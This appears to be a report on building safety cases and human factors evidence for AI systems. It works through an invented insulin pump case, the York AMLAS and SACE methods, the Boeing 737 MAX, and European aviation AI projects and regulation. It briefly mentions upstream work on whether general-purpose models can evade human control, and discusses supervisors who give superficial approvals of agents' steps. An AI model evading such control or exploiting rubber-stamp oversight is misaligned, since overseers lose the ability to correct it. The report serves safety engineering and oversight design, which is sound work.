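*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes three basic parts of a safety case. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is the facts that support it, and an argument is the reasoning that connects the two. Most safety cases also state the context, or conditions, in which the claim applies and the assumptions the team accepts without proof.

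Suppose a mother wants to convince a school of her claim that her son can safely cycle there alone. Her evidence is ten rides he made without a mistake while she rode behind him. Her argument is that he will meet the same junctions and similar traffic when alone. The context is this route in daylight, and she assumes he will ride as carefully when she isn't there.

Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that a safety argument is valid only while its context still applies. The ten daylight rides, for example, are a poor guide to the ride home after dark in December.

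Teams often draw the safety case as a diagram in which the top claim branches into smaller claims until each can be supported directly by evidence. They can also start from a pattern, a ready-made argument with blanks to fill in. Patterns save work, but Paterson and colleagues warn that reusing an argument where it does not fit can be dangerous.

### One branch for the insulin pump

The branch below supports one claim in the pump's safety case. The test results and the software version are invented.

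| No. | Part | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claim | Nurses detect and correct unsafe dose changes in time |
| | Context | Adult intensive care in one hospital, at most three patients per nurse, software version 3.1, nurses who have had the standard training. "In time" means within 15 minutes of reaching the alarm threshold for falling blood sugar, or within 30 minutes if no alarm sounds |
| | Argument | An unsafe dose either sets off an alarm (1.2) or does not (1.3), and the team knows what the nurse has to do in both cases (1.1) |
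| 1.1 | Claim | The team has identified the nurse's tasks and the likely failures |
| | Evidence | The HTA of tasks 4 and 5, which nurses from different shifts checked at the bedside, and the SHERPA, STPA and FRAM results |
| 1.2 | Claim | In 95% of alarms for falling blood sugar, the nurse stops the insulin and gives glucose within 15 minutes |
| | Evidence | The time budget: the alarm gives 30 minutes, and the response and treatment take 23. Scenario E: 29 of 30 nurses succeeded |
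| | Assumption | A second nurse is within reach if two pumps sound at once |
| 1.3 | Claim | Nurses find at least 80% of the dangerous doses that set off no alarm |
| | Evidence | Scenario A: 28 of 30 nurses questioned the dose |
| | Assumption | Nurses watch the pump as carefully on an ordinary night as they did in the test |

A complete branch would need another claim for the alarm at the pump's highest rate, with scenario C as evidence.

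An assessor can start at the bottom of the case and check whether each piece of evidence is strong enough for the claim above it. The evidence in 1.2 is too weak, because one failure among 30 nurses is consistent with a true failure rate of up to 15%. The test therefore supports a claim of 85%, not 95%. The team can make a weaker claim or run a bigger test, which would need 59 nurses with no failures to support 95%.

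The weakest part of the argument is 1.3. Its test result passes, but no evidence supports the assumption that nurses will be as careful on the ward as they were in the test. The top claim is also worded more confidently than a figure of 80% justifies. At the rate assumed earlier, 100 pumps would give 438 dangerous doses a year without an alarm. If nurses find 80% of these, about 88 go uncorrected, and if they find half, 219 do. The top claim should state the expected number of uncorrected doses so that the hospital can decide whether to accept that risk.

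Writers of safety cases may overlook such gaps because they are looking for evidence that supports the claim. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* lists confirmation bias among its criticisms, along with a lack of guidance on building good arguments and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. One precaution is to ask someone outside the team to write down what would make each claim false.

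### AMLAS: the machine-learning component

Researchers at the University of York have published two methods for building safety cases for AI. The first covers only the machine-learning component, which in the pump is the model that chooses the dose. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

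1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the component has to meet.
2. Turn those into requirements that suit a model, such as maximum error rates.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and choose between candidates.
5. Verify the model on inputs that were not in its training data.
6. Install the component in the system and test it there.

Each stage produces part of the argument, and a bad result can send the team back to an earlier stage.

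Evidence about people matters most in the first two stages. Hawkins and colleagues advise teams to consider anyone who oversees the component or takes over when it fails, and to allow for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. In their example of cancer screening, the acceptable error rates depend on how well human experts do the same task and how much they check the model's results.

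For the pump, this means that the model's allowed error rate depends on how many of its errors nurses catch. Suppose the hospital accepts one uncorrected dangerous dose in every 10,000 hours. If nurses catch 80% of dangerous doses, the model can give one every 2,000 hours. If nurses on the ward catch only 60%, one goes uncorrected every 5,000 hours, twice the accepted rate, even though the model has met its requirement.

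Applying AMLAS would not reveal this mistake, because the method starts from the system's safety requirements and explicitly assumes they are correct. The advice about oversight and automation bias also appears in a note, and Hawkins and colleagues use notes only to clarify. A team can therefore complete the required steps with little evidence about people. Preston and colleagues describe a project that applied AMLAS to AI for sepsis treatment, and think several of its stages would have benefited from a study of the wider work system.

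AMLAS is mainly for models that finish learning before use, whereas the pump keeps learning from its patient. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, considers that assuring continuous learning is probably infeasible in most cases, because the team would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe. The pump's manufacturer could reduce the problem by keeping the model fixed and letting the pump adjust only a few values for each patient, within limits the team has tested.

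### SACE: the whole autonomous system

York's second method covers the system around the component. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) revises a document that first appeared in 2022. Its top-level argument is that the system is safe within a defined operating context and remains safe if it leaves that context.

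The method has eight stages. The team defines the operating context, identifies hazardous scenarios and writes a safe operating concept, which sets out how the system must behave in those scenarios. It then derives detailed requirements, justifies the design and looks for failures that the design itself introduces. The last two stages cover operation outside the defined context and verification.

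One of Hawkins and colleagues' examples of the second stage is an autonomous insulin pump. The pump can raise, lower, maintain or stop the infusion. For each option, the analyst compares the patient's real blood sugar with the pump's estimate. In one hazardous scenario, the pump maintains the rate while the blood sugar rises, which could happen even if its estimate is correct.

Nurses and doctors first enter this analysis as people the pump interacts with. They also affect how serious an error becomes, because a wrongly reduced dose could be fatal if no clinician notices it. Their largest part comes in the seventh stage, when a system outside its limits may hand control to a person. Hawkins and colleagues describe five difficulties, and the methods in earlier sections can supply evidence on each:

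- **Time:** the person may need too long to take over safely. The time budget and scenario E address this.
- **Monitoring:** people watch automation poorly over long periods. Scenario A provides some evidence, but over less than a shift.
- **Competence:** people who rarely take over lose practice. Repeating the tests after months of use would show how much skill nurses have lost.
- **Unsafe override:** a person may take over from a system that was behaving safely. Scenario B tests this with a large but correct dose change.
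- **Authority:** it may be unclear who is in control. The interdependence table led to a requirement for a constant display of this.

Hawkins and colleagues report that drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise the steering after taking over an automated car. Driving research cited in Sujan and colleagues' pump study gave a figure of up to eight seconds for regaining full control. The two figures may measure different things, so a team that uses a published figure has to check what counted as regaining control.

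This list of difficulties is also a note, but SACE does require the team to identify unsafe transitions between autonomous and manual operation, so a serious assessor would expect evidence about handover. The verification stage is less helpful. It discusses testing, simulation and mathematical proof, and whether the tests cover the requirements, operating domain, scenarios and rare events, but it does not separately discuss whether they cover the range of users. A team can deal with this by including users in its description of the operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues recommend separate entries for children and adults in the domain of a self-driving shuttle bus. The pump's team could list permanent and agency nurses separately, and would then have to test the pump with both.

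SACE covers only the work a team does before deploying the system. It also assesses one system at a time, so it does not explicitly address the risks of several autonomous systems working together.

### What York's own projects did

Preston and colleagues reviewed 22 projects from York's programme, and only the ambulance project had studied the wider work system. It used a model from patient safety research that covers people, tasks, tools, the organisation, and the physical and external environments.

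More commonly, teams consulted stakeholders, for example by convening a panel on unmanned ships or surveying carers about a home robot. Some teams also used "human-centred" more narrowly than Preston and colleagues do. One project called its framework human-centred because the framework predicted how drivers would take over from an automated car. Preston and colleagues welcome the project's work with users but do not consider the project human-centred, because it focused on the driver and the car.

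The count of one depends on what the reviewers chose to include. A project on self-driving vehicles used FRAM as well as STPA, and the review's table describes a project on medication management as focusing on "the clinical system rather than the technology itself". Another reader might have counted either or both. The reviewers give no criteria for their decision, and they were assessing finished projects from their own programme. Even a count of three would leave 19 projects without such a study, so the main finding would still hold.

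*Disentangling Innovation Practices in Automation-Adopting Organizations* (2026) reports a similar order of work from interviews outside the programme, with practitioners designing workers' roles in detail only after they have shown that the technology works. One said that questions about the process come "too late in the game". The practitioners expected automation to replace the safety operators from their pilot tests, but some still relied on people in their contingency plans. One organisation had trained 26 employees to use an automated wheelchair and reset it after a malfunction.

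Preston and colleagues planned a human-centred assurance framework to fill the gap. They intended to draw its first requirements from the project review and a literature review, and suggested refining it through focus groups and consensus work to fit with AMLAS and SACE. The July 2026 revision of SACE mainly changed the verification stage, and its change history does not mention the framework. In *Human factors in the age of AI*, Vatn and Myklebust (2026) also describe a lack of human factors standards for modern AI, and consider the treatment of the subject in the next edition of the main functional safety standard "limited and largely implicit".

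### How a safety case goes out of date

The pump's safety case describes the software, the ward and the staff as they were during the tests. Any of these can change without anyone updating the document.

The software may change without the hospital's knowledge. Lee and colleagues point out that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and can update without notice, so the owner cannot keep the version it tested. Vatn and Myklebust explain that designers of older, rule-based software could test and improve it until it was ready, but user testing has no clear end point when retraining keeps changing the model.

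The team needs a new task analysis only when a change adds, removes or reassigns a task, alters the plan for when people do it, or changes what they need to know. For other changes, it can repeat the affected measurements. The examples below apply this rule to the pump.

| Change | What it undermines | New task analysis? |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer retrains the model but leaves the screens and alarms alone | The test results, because the new errors may be harder to notice | No, but repeat the tests of the model and the tests with nurses |
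| The hospital starts using the pump for women in labour | The context, and probably most of the tasks | Yes, for the whole job |
| Each nurse gets a fourth patient | The time budget and the plan for supervising the pump | Yes, for tasks 4 and 5 |
| Staff begin to watch all the pumps from a central room | The division of work | Yes, for the whole job |
| Most nurses have not set a dose by hand for six months | Evidence that they can take over | No, but give them practice and repeat the tests |
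| A near miss involves a step that nobody had listed | Claim 1.1 | Yes, for the affected task |

The answer in the first row can change to "yes" later. If the retrained model raises more false alarms, nurses may begin finishing other work before they respond, which changes the plan for task 5. The team would discover this only by watching work on the ward.

### An updatable process

Post, Woods and IJtsma (2025), in *An Updatable Process to Assess Human Interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, propose a way to track such changes. Their paper, which the Safety-Critical Systems Club published for its 2026 symposium, starts from the observation that systems often break down because designers misjudged how people would interact with them.

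In this process, designers or evaluators use the Design Characteristics Diagram and the What's Next Diagram to work through a variety of scenarios and assess how features of the design help people anticipate events and stay in control. This reveals the assumptions about users on which the design depends. The team documents the conditions in which each assumption holds and the evidence for it. It then repeats the assessment on a schedule and whenever a signal from operation suggests that an assumption may have failed.

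For the pump, an assumption about anticipation might be that a nurse who sees the uncertainty marker expects the dose to change. An assumption about control might be that a nurse reaches the bed within five minutes of an alarm 95% of the time. The hospital needs a way to measure whether each assumption holds and a threshold at which it will act.

Some assumptions are much easier to check than others. A ward with 20 pumps has about 196 alerts a week. If nurses respond late to 5% of them, the ward should see about ten late responses a week. If the rate doubles to 10%, the number should rise to about 20, and the hospital would probably notice within a few weeks.

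The assumption behind 1.3, the weakest link, takes much longer to check. In three months, the same 20 pumps would give about 22 dangerous doses without an alarm. Nurses who find 80% of these would miss four or five. Suppose the hospital reviews the safety case whenever nurses miss eight or more doses in a quarter. If the miss rate doubled to 40%, the hospital would have a 71% chance of detecting this in the first quarter. It would also get a false warning about once every 18 quarters. These figures assume that regular blood samples reveal every dangerous dose, so in practice the check would be weaker.

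The process also relies on people to recognise their assumptions. A team that works on an open ward may never write down that nurses can hear the alarm from the next bed. If the hospital later moves to single rooms, no measurement will be in place to show that this is no longer true.

### General-purpose models and agents

The insulin pump performs one task, whereas a general-purpose model, or an agent built on one, can summarise a patient's notes, plan a rota or write software. This makes a task analysis harder to start, because an HTA needs a goal at the top and each user brings a new one. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and that its behaviour varies with the instructions it receives.

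A hierarchical task analysis (HTA) of a general-purpose agent will be incomplete, however long the task list, because the analyst does not know all the goals. The number of possible actions is a smaller problem. An agent that can take any of 20 actions at each of five steps has 3.2 million possible sequences, but a nurse's shift also contains an enormous number, and analysts using HTA handle these by grouping actions under goals.

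#### Assure each use separately

*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of safety work. Downstream work assesses a system in its context of use, as traditional safety engineering does. Upstream work concerns the general-purpose model itself, including whether it can evade human control or give instructions for making bombs.

A hospital could take the downstream approach to a language model that drafts handover notes from the pump's records. The task has a clear goal, nurses can describe how they do it now, and the team can plant errors in the drafts to see whether nurses find them. The safety case would cover only handover notes, so the hospital would have no evidence about what happens if a nurse asks the same model what dose to give. The team would also have to rely on upstream work for dangers that do not come from the ward, and an update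 to the model could affect every downstream case at once.

#### Restrict the tasks

Designers can shorten the task list by limiting what the system can do. For example, the hospital could let the model read the pump's records but give it no access to the controls. This is easier to verify than an instruction to discuss only handovers, because an engineer can check whether the model is connected to the controls. Deciding whether a request is about a handover takes judgement, since a question such as "Was the rate too high last night?" could be part of a handover or a request for advice on the next dose.

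The same difficulty arises in SACE with the boundary of an operating domain. Hawkins and colleagues accept that no system will recognise the boundary perfectly, and suggest leaving a margin by setting tighter limits than the real ones. For the language model, that would mean refusing some legitimate questions about past doses. Each restriction also removes some of the flexibility for which the hospital bought a general-purpose model.

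#### Analyse the supervisor's work

The tasks of a person supervising an agent are more predictable than the agent's own tasks, which may be open-ended. The supervisor gives an instruction, follows progress, approves or rejects risky steps, interrupts if necessary and checks the result. An analyst can describe this work with an HTA, predict errors in it and set time limits, even without knowing what the agent will do next.

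This matters because partial automation has so far depended heavily on such supervisors. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) describes human oversight as a central safeguard in partly automated tasks such as diagnosis and driving. Adelard recommends assessing the whole system, including its operators, before assessing the AI component, and expects that operators may have to diagnose an AI's faults as they emerge. Diagnosing faults is much harder than approving a step, and cognitive task analysis could help identify the signs that experienced supervisors look for.

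A simple time budget can show when one person has too many agents. Suppose each agent asks for approval every 20 minutes and a proper review takes four minutes. Each agent then takes up 12 minutes of the supervisor's hour, so five agents fill it. Eight agents make 24 requests an hour, which would need 96 minutes of review. To keep up, the supervisor can spend at most two and a half minutes on each request, and only by never following progress or checking finished work. The log would still show a prompt approval for every request, though many of the reviews would be as superficial as those that *Looks Fine to Me* describes.

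The team could limit each supervisor to three or four agents. Those agents could still make requests at the same moment, so the team would also need to decide what each agent does while it waits. Alternatively, the team could let the agents take low-risk steps without approval, but someone would have to decide in advance which steps are low-risk, which brings back part of the original problem.

Analysing the supervisor's work does not show whether the supervisor knows enough to judge the result. A nurse can check a summary of last night's doses but may be unable to check the program that an agent wrote to produce it. The hospital can match permissions to expertise, so that a nurse can approve the summary but only someone who can read the code can approve the program.

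## Applications in aviation

Pilots have used autopilots and other automation for decades but still make little use of AI. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that no AI-based system is in operational use in cockpits or air traffic control rooms, apart from tools for tasks that are not safety-critical, such as weather prediction. The evidence about human factors methods in aviation therefore comes from older automation and from AI prototypes in simulators.

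### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered the Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that tilted the horizontal tail to push the nose down when the aircraft seemed close to a stall. MCAS followed fixed rules and contained no AI. It relied on one sensor at a time and could act repeatedly.

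Boeing's safety assessment considered that MCAS might move the tail when it shouldn't. The company assumed that pilots would quickly recognise the movement and counter it, using a procedure they already knew for a tail that keeps moving by itself. The transport committee of the US House of Representatives reported in 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would react within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react in a simulator and described the outcome as catastrophic.

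The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found in September 2019 that Boeing had also tested the assumption in a simulator, but had simulated only the tail movement and not the faulty sensor that would cause it. The test pilots therefore did not get the other warnings that the sensor would set off. The table below compares the assumption with the accidents, using the stages of the insulin pump's time budget.

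| Stage | What Boeing assumed | What the crews faced |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Pilots feel the nose drop and react at once | The control column was already shaking to warn of a stall, and the speed and altitude readings disagreed |
| Understand | The fault resembles one that pilots train for | The movement stopped when pilots used the trim switches, then began again seconds later. Nobody had told the Indonesian crew that MCAS existed |
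| Decide | Pilots recall the right procedure | Several warnings competed for attention, with different checklists |
| Act | Pilots cut power to the tail's motor and fly on | The Ethiopian crew cut the power but then could not move the tail by hand |

The NTSB concluded that none of the three crews had responded in the way Boeing's assessment assumed. The assumption had some basis, however. One of those crews faced the same fault on the Indonesian aircraft's previous flight, eventually cut power to the stabilizer trim motor, and landed safely.

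In a hierarchical task analysis (HTA), the assumption about how pilots respond applies to one operation, "respond to unwanted nose-down movement". For that operation, the analyst has to list everything the pilot sees, hears and feels when the sensor fails, including the shaking column. With that list, a team could have put ordinary airline pilots in a simulator, failed the sensor without warning and timed each stage of their response. HTA would not have guaranteed such a test, though. An analyst who started from "MCAS moves the tail", as Boeing did, would have left out the same warnings that Boeing did. The task analysis therefore also needed a failure analysis that worked back to the sensor.

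The NTSB made seven recommendations to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). It asked the FAA to require Boeing, and the makers of other airliners, to consider how all the alerts from a failure would affect pilots' responses. It also asked the FAA to work with human factors experts to develop methods for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures. Boeing meanwhile made the aircraft less dependent on those responses by changing MCAS, which now compares two sensors and acts only once each time the aircraft nears a stall.

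### The cockpit rule CS 25.1302

European regulators already had a rule on whether pilots can use their equipment. CS 25.1302 has applied to new large aeroplane designs since 2007, and the United States adopted its own version in 2013, after Boeing had applied to certify the MAX. In outline, the manufacturer has to show that trained pilots can do their tasks safely with the equipment, which means that:

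- pilots get the controls and information they need, in a clear form and quickly enough for the urgency of the task;
- the equipment behaves predictably and lets pilots intervene in a way that suits the task;
- pilots can, as far as practicable, manage the errors that people can reasonably be expected to make with it.

The manufacturer has to show this for each piece of equipment, both alone and in combination with the rest. Boeing's simulator test did not cover the combination. However, the rule concerns equipment intended for pilots to use. MCAS had no display or switch of its own, so an engineer could easily think of it as part of the aircraft's handling and not as something pilots had to understand.

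Kirwan (2025) notes in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* that Europe has no equivalent regulation to protect controllers in air traffic management, only comparable guidance from its air traffic research programme. The paper comes from HAIKU, a European project that used this guidance as a starting point for AI.

### HAIKU's tower assistant

HAIKU studied six uses of AI. Two were in the cockpit, one to help a startled pilot and one to suggest alternative airports. The others were an assistant for tower controllers, a manager for drone traffic in cities, a safety dashboard for London Luton Airport and a chatbot for passengers. Some could save a lot of time. Kirwan reports that a crew can need 12 to 15 minutes to choose a new destination when bad weather closes the planned one, while the tool that suggests airports offers up to three options in less than a minute.

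The project published most about its tower assistant, built for Alicante, a busy Spanish airport with one runway. A learned model predicts when each arriving aircraft will land, and a conventional optimiser then works out the best order for landings and take-offs. If an arriving aircraft is approaching too fast for a planned take-off to go first, the assistant moves the landing ahead of the take-off and makes the aircraft's electronic labels, called strips, blink on the controller's screen. The controller accepts the change by following it, or rejects it by clearing the departing aircraft first. If the controller does nothing, the blinking stops after ten seconds and the new order stays on the screen.

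The controller still has to give every clearance by radio, and the project classified the assistant as EASA level 2A, where the user keeps full authority. But a controller who was looking out of the window for those ten seconds looks back at a screen that shows a different plan and no longer draws attention to the change.

#### Sequence diagrams and SHELL

The team added columns to the usual operations sequence diagrams to record what the controller probably believed and what the AI had calculated at each moment, so that analysts could look for mismatches. In the example of the fast arrival, the controller is at first unaware of the problem. Ten seconds later the strips are blinking, and the diagram records that the controller is now aware of the change. That entry is a prediction about recognition, like Boeing's, and needs the same kind of test.

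In *A Human Centric Design Approach for Future Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*, Kirwan, Venditti and colleagues (2024) combined these diagrams with SHELL, the checklist of poor fits between a person and their surroundings. They identified a design need from each of four scenarios.

| Part of SHELL | What happens | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Software (procedures) | The controller disagrees with the new order and clears a different aircraft | The order has to adapt to what the controller does |
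| Hardware | The connection fails, so changes never reach the screen | The controller can always see whether the connection is working |
| Environment | Flying-school aircraft arrive unannounced, and the controller adds their strips by hand | The assistant puts manually added strips in order too |
| Liveware (other people) | A new controller takes over during a change of order | The handover checklist covers the assistant, and the screen makes the current order clear at once |

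The lost connection is the most worrying of these because the old order would look as valid as a new one. The method was also quick. Kirwan and colleagues say each analysis typically took one to five days, plus preparation.

Finding a problem did not always lead to a solution. During a design review, the team was asked whether controllers could tell when the AI had dealt with the situation behind an alert. The team answered yes, because arrows on the strips marked the change, but noted in the same entry that some participants in the first simulation had missed the arrows, which might need to be more apparent. In the second simulation, controllers still asked for changes of order to be more prominent. Either nobody had changed the display enough, or controllers under pressure needed something other than a clearer arrow.

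#### The HAZOP session

Between the two simulations, six people spent a day on a HAZOP, a method that uses guide words to identify ways a step could deviate from what was intended. They included three controllers who had used the prototype and a tower supervisor who managed the product. The group considered normal use, a handover between controllers, and a pilot aborting a landing at the last moment, which can disrupt the whole sequence.

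The guide word "not done" covered the case where the assistant failed to notice the fast arrival. Stroeve and colleagues report that the group saw no safety consequence, because the controller would change the order anyway, though perhaps a little late because they had come to rely on the assistant. "Other than" covered a false alarm, which the group considered more serious because it could produce a dangerous order and damage trust.

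The first judgement is questionable because it treats the controller as an independent check on the AI, although the group accepted that reliance would weaken that check. To address this, the group recommended including AI failures in later simulations to see whether controllers noticed them. It also discussed training controllers to recognise false alarms and limiting how many strips the assistant could move at once. Controllers proposed using the assistant only some of the time to keep up their skills, much as Bainbridge had suggested for plant operators.

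No data scientists took part, so the session covered what appeared on the screen but not how the data or the model might fail. The controllers left more confident that they could compensate for the assistant's failures. This may help the assistant gain acceptance, but the controllers had only discussed the failures and had not had to catch any.

### The assistant for startled pilots

A sudden event such as a lightning strike can disrupt a pilot's thinking for about 20 seconds. HAIKU's assistant for a pilot flying alone detects this reaction by measuring the pilot's breathing, heart rate and skin conductance. It also tracks the pilot's eyes, compares where the pilot is looking with where the emergency procedure requires attention, and highlights the instrument the pilot should check next. The pilot can switch the assistant off at any time.

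Five pilots tried the first version in a simulator. They liked the colour coding but found red too strong, and they were too busy to use an extra display beside them. They suggested adding a voice, so the next version, which 12 pilots tested, could call out "vertical speed!" as well as highlight the dial.

A review against HAIKU's human factors requirements then identified 27 issues for the designers to consider, through either design changes or tests in the second simulation. Several concerned the display, such as whether pilots could tell that the assistant was on. Others concerned pilots' trust and keeping an overview of the whole emergency. Another was whether the assistant might interfere with other alerts. After the MAX accidents, that issue should be near the top of the list, because the assistant adds highlights and a voice to the cockpit when other warnings are likely to be sounding.

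Kirwan writes that the assistant helped startled pilots regain awareness and control quickly, but doesn't report how long they took or how pilots did without it. In April 2025, the team was still analysing the second simulation. The count of 27 issues is also hard to interpret. The review gave the designers plenty to discuss, but the count doesn't show how many of the issues were serious or how many the pilots would have raised anyway.

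### A list of 165 requirements

Kirwan wrote the requirements as questions for design teams, drawing on the history of human factors, existing guidance and the AI Act. The questions fall into eight areas. The paper gives a total of 165 questions, although the counts for its separate topics add up to 167.

| Area | Questions | A typical concern |
|---|---|---|
| Human-centred design | 5 | Whether users take part in hazard analyses |
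| Roles and responsibilities | 30 | Whether someone has enough information to take over when the AI unexpectedly gives up control |
| Sense-making | 44 | Whether users can ask how uncertain a recommendation is |
| Communication | 21 | Whether users know the limits of the AI's language abilities |
| Teamworking | 11 | Whether enough skilled staff are present to recover from an AI failure |
| Errors and failures | 13 | Whether users have seen the AI give wrong advice in training |
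| Competence and training | 18 | Which new skills users need |
| Organisational readiness | 25 | Staffing, acceptance, ethics and well-being |

EASA's guidance contains 51 of HAIKU's requirements. Most of the difference comes from HAIKU's wider purpose. A regulator wants to know whether a system is safe enough to approve, while a project team must also consider whether controllers will accept it and how it will affect their jobs. A team answers the questions at different stages. For example, there is little point in addressing the last two areas until the product is nearly finished.

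A team and a human factors specialist usually needed a full day to go through the list. The project later turned the list into a web application with 180 requirements, and the tower team answered the 95 that suited its prototype. The review found that the assistant could not show how uncertain its predictions were or which data it had ignored. The designers agreed that they could add both to the assistant's more detailed explanations.

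The weakness of this approach is that the designers largely assess their own work. When asked whether people could detect the AI's errors and intervene, the teams answered yes for all three assistants in Kirwan's paper, because participants had noticed when something was wrong, usually after a mistake in the AI's database. But this doesn't show whether participants missed other errors. To find out, somebody has to know in advance which outputs are wrong, as in the insulin pump's test with planted errors.

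The list has led to design changes, and the teams found it useful. Those are reasonable first aims for a new checklist, but all the assistants were prototypes, and no comparison group designed the same assistants without the list. Barry Kirwan also led or co-wrote all the HAIKU evaluations described here, including the one with the Dutch aerospace laboratory NLR that follows. A trial by a group with no stake in the list would help show whether others benefit from it as much.

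### The final tower results and NLR's framework

The second tower simulation took place in spring 2025. Eight licensed controllers worked one at a time in a full training simulator of the Alicante tower, with up to 40 arrivals and departures an hour. Each first learned to use the assistant and could then choose whether to use it.

Stroeve and colleagues report that all eight controllers agreed the assistant adapted properly to their decisions. They generally found its explanations clear, though some wanted them earlier to have more time to react. They valued it most as an extra safety net that could warn them of conflicts. It was less successful at its original purpose of improving runway use, because controllers found it rather cautious and it could not adjust to their individual styles.

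The simulation did not test whether controllers would notice wrong advice, despite the HAZOP recommendation to do so. This is a large gap because the arrival model was trained on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic and might do worse with real winds or unusual aircraft. Even if all eight controllers had caught a planted error, the true rate of missed errors could still be as high as 31%, at 95% confidence.

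NLR's framework at least makes such a gap visible. A team using it describes the whole system, lists the conditions that can vary and builds critical scenarios from them. The team rates the design as acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable in up to ten areas, including safety, human factors, efficiency and legal liability. If the evidence is not enough to choose between two ratings, the team records both. It then improves either the design or the evidence and repeats the cycle.

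In one of the tower scenarios, a distracted controller does not see the assistant move a take-off ahead of a landing. The controller looks back at the screen, hesitates over the new order and then follows it, but the arriving aircraft is already too close and its pilots have to break off the landing. In another scenario, the controller overrules the assistant, which is dangerous if the assistant's prediction was right and helpful if it was wrong. A rule that controllers should always follow the assistant, or always trust themselves, would therefore sometimes fail.

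The team rated seven of the ten areas. It rated safety and human factors as acceptable or tolerable, with undetected errors and over-reliance as possible problems. It judged that responsibility and liability might be unacceptable, partly because a controller could be liable after following bad advice. The team concluded that the prototype was not ready for trials in a working tower and proposed planting errors in future simulations. It also wanted the assistant to show how certain its advice was, and controllers to sometimes work without it.

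These ratings are judgements, and Stroeve and colleagues call them illustrative. They have not compared the framework with any other. The framework excludes generative AI and systems that keep learning in use, so it would exclude the insulin pump in its original form.

By the project's estimates, the simulation took 720 person-days if everyone involved worked full time throughout, while the other six methods together took 75, including seven for the HAZOP. It makes sense to use those six methods first, but they can only suggest that controllers might miss an error. Once a project has paid for the simulator and the controllers, planting a few errors to test this would probably add little to the cost.

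### What developers find difficult

NLR also helped find out what developers were struggling with. In *Human-AI Teaming* (Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues, 2025), researchers from NLR and the German Aerospace Center describe a workshop for JARVIS, another European project on AI assistants for cockpits, control towers and airports. Twenty practitioners, including managers, engineers and human factors specialists, produced 103 statements about their difficulties. Two of the researchers sorted these statements into 13 topics.

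Human-centred design came up most often, with 15 mentions, mainly because developers did not know how to present enough information without overwhelming the user. Trust followed with 11 and interaction with 10, while errors and failures received only five. Developers also wanted to know how to measure whether a person and an AI work well together, and which data about operators they could legally record.

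The researchers compared these topics with a 2022 report on research needs by the US National Academies. Most overlapped, but researchers were more interested in AI as a teammate than the developers were. One developer asked, "Do we want an AI teammate or do we want a smart system?" The developers thought their products were closer to clever tools and still several steps from being teammates. The Academies had also found no clear guidelines on practical matters such as how dynamic an assistant should be.

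The counts are a weak guide to what matters most, because the workshop lasted 25 minutes and each group competed to list the most difficulties for a product its members were not working on. The five mentions of errors may mean that developers had the subject under control, or that they had not yet thought much about it.

### Rules in Europe and the United States

The EU AI Act does not ban language models from safety-critical systems, although Kirwan states that EU law currently rules them out because they make things up. The Act prohibits certain practices, such as social scoring, and sets requirements for high-risk uses, but it does not exclude any type of model from those uses. EASA included language models in its plans for AI, but its 2024 guidance did not yet cover them. A developer who wanted to put one in a cockpit would therefore have faced a serious obstacle, because there was no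 agreed way to show that it was safe.

The AI Act also works less directly in aviation than in medicine. It requires lawmakers and regulators to take its high-risk requirements into account in aviation's own rules, rather than applying them to aircraft itself. EASA made its first formal proposal for doing so, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. The proposal responds to the part of the Act that contains Article 14 on human oversight. Unmanned Airspace reports that the proposal covers EASA's Level 1 (assistance to people) and Level 2 (human-AI teaming). According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), human factors is one of its main subjects, alongside AI assurance and ethics.

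The first proposal sets out a general framework, and EASA planned a second for 2026 to build it into the rules for each part of aviation. The regulations EASA intends to amend include those on equipment and on pilots' and controllers' licences, so new duties could eventually extend to training.

EASA's 2024 guidance gives the clearest picture of what the agency expects on human factors. It divides the subject into explanations for users, human-AI teaming, the style of interaction, and the management of errors and failures. Applicants should design the system to tolerate users' mistakes and time explanations according to how urgent the situation is. They should also document how they collected users' views during development and what they did with them.

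HAIKU shows how much interpretation this leaves to a design team. For the tower assistant, the team turned the objective on timing into a requirement that explanations appear "with minimum delay". The requirement set no limit in seconds, so the assistant could not clearly fail it. When some controllers said they needed more time, the team recorded the timing as mostly appropriate. A time budget for the controller's decision would have given the team a figure to test against.

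In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of its guidance. The draft adds Level 3 and techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also considers operations with a remote user or no user present. The time a remote user needs to notice and understand a problem is even more important, because someone outside the aircraft cannot feel it start to descend.

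The United States has taken a more gradual course. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety proposes to work within existing aviation rules and gain experience with lower-risk uses first. It treats models that stay fixed after training separately from those that keep learning. Kirwan describes it as more concerned with safety in general than with human factors, though it firmly opposes describing AI as if it were a person. The roadmap creates no new duties for manufacturers, but existing duties still apply to aircraft with AI. These include the American version of CS 25.1302 and a law Congress passed after the MAX accidents, which requires new airliner designs to have alerting systems that help pilots decide which problem to deal with first.

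## Applications in medicine

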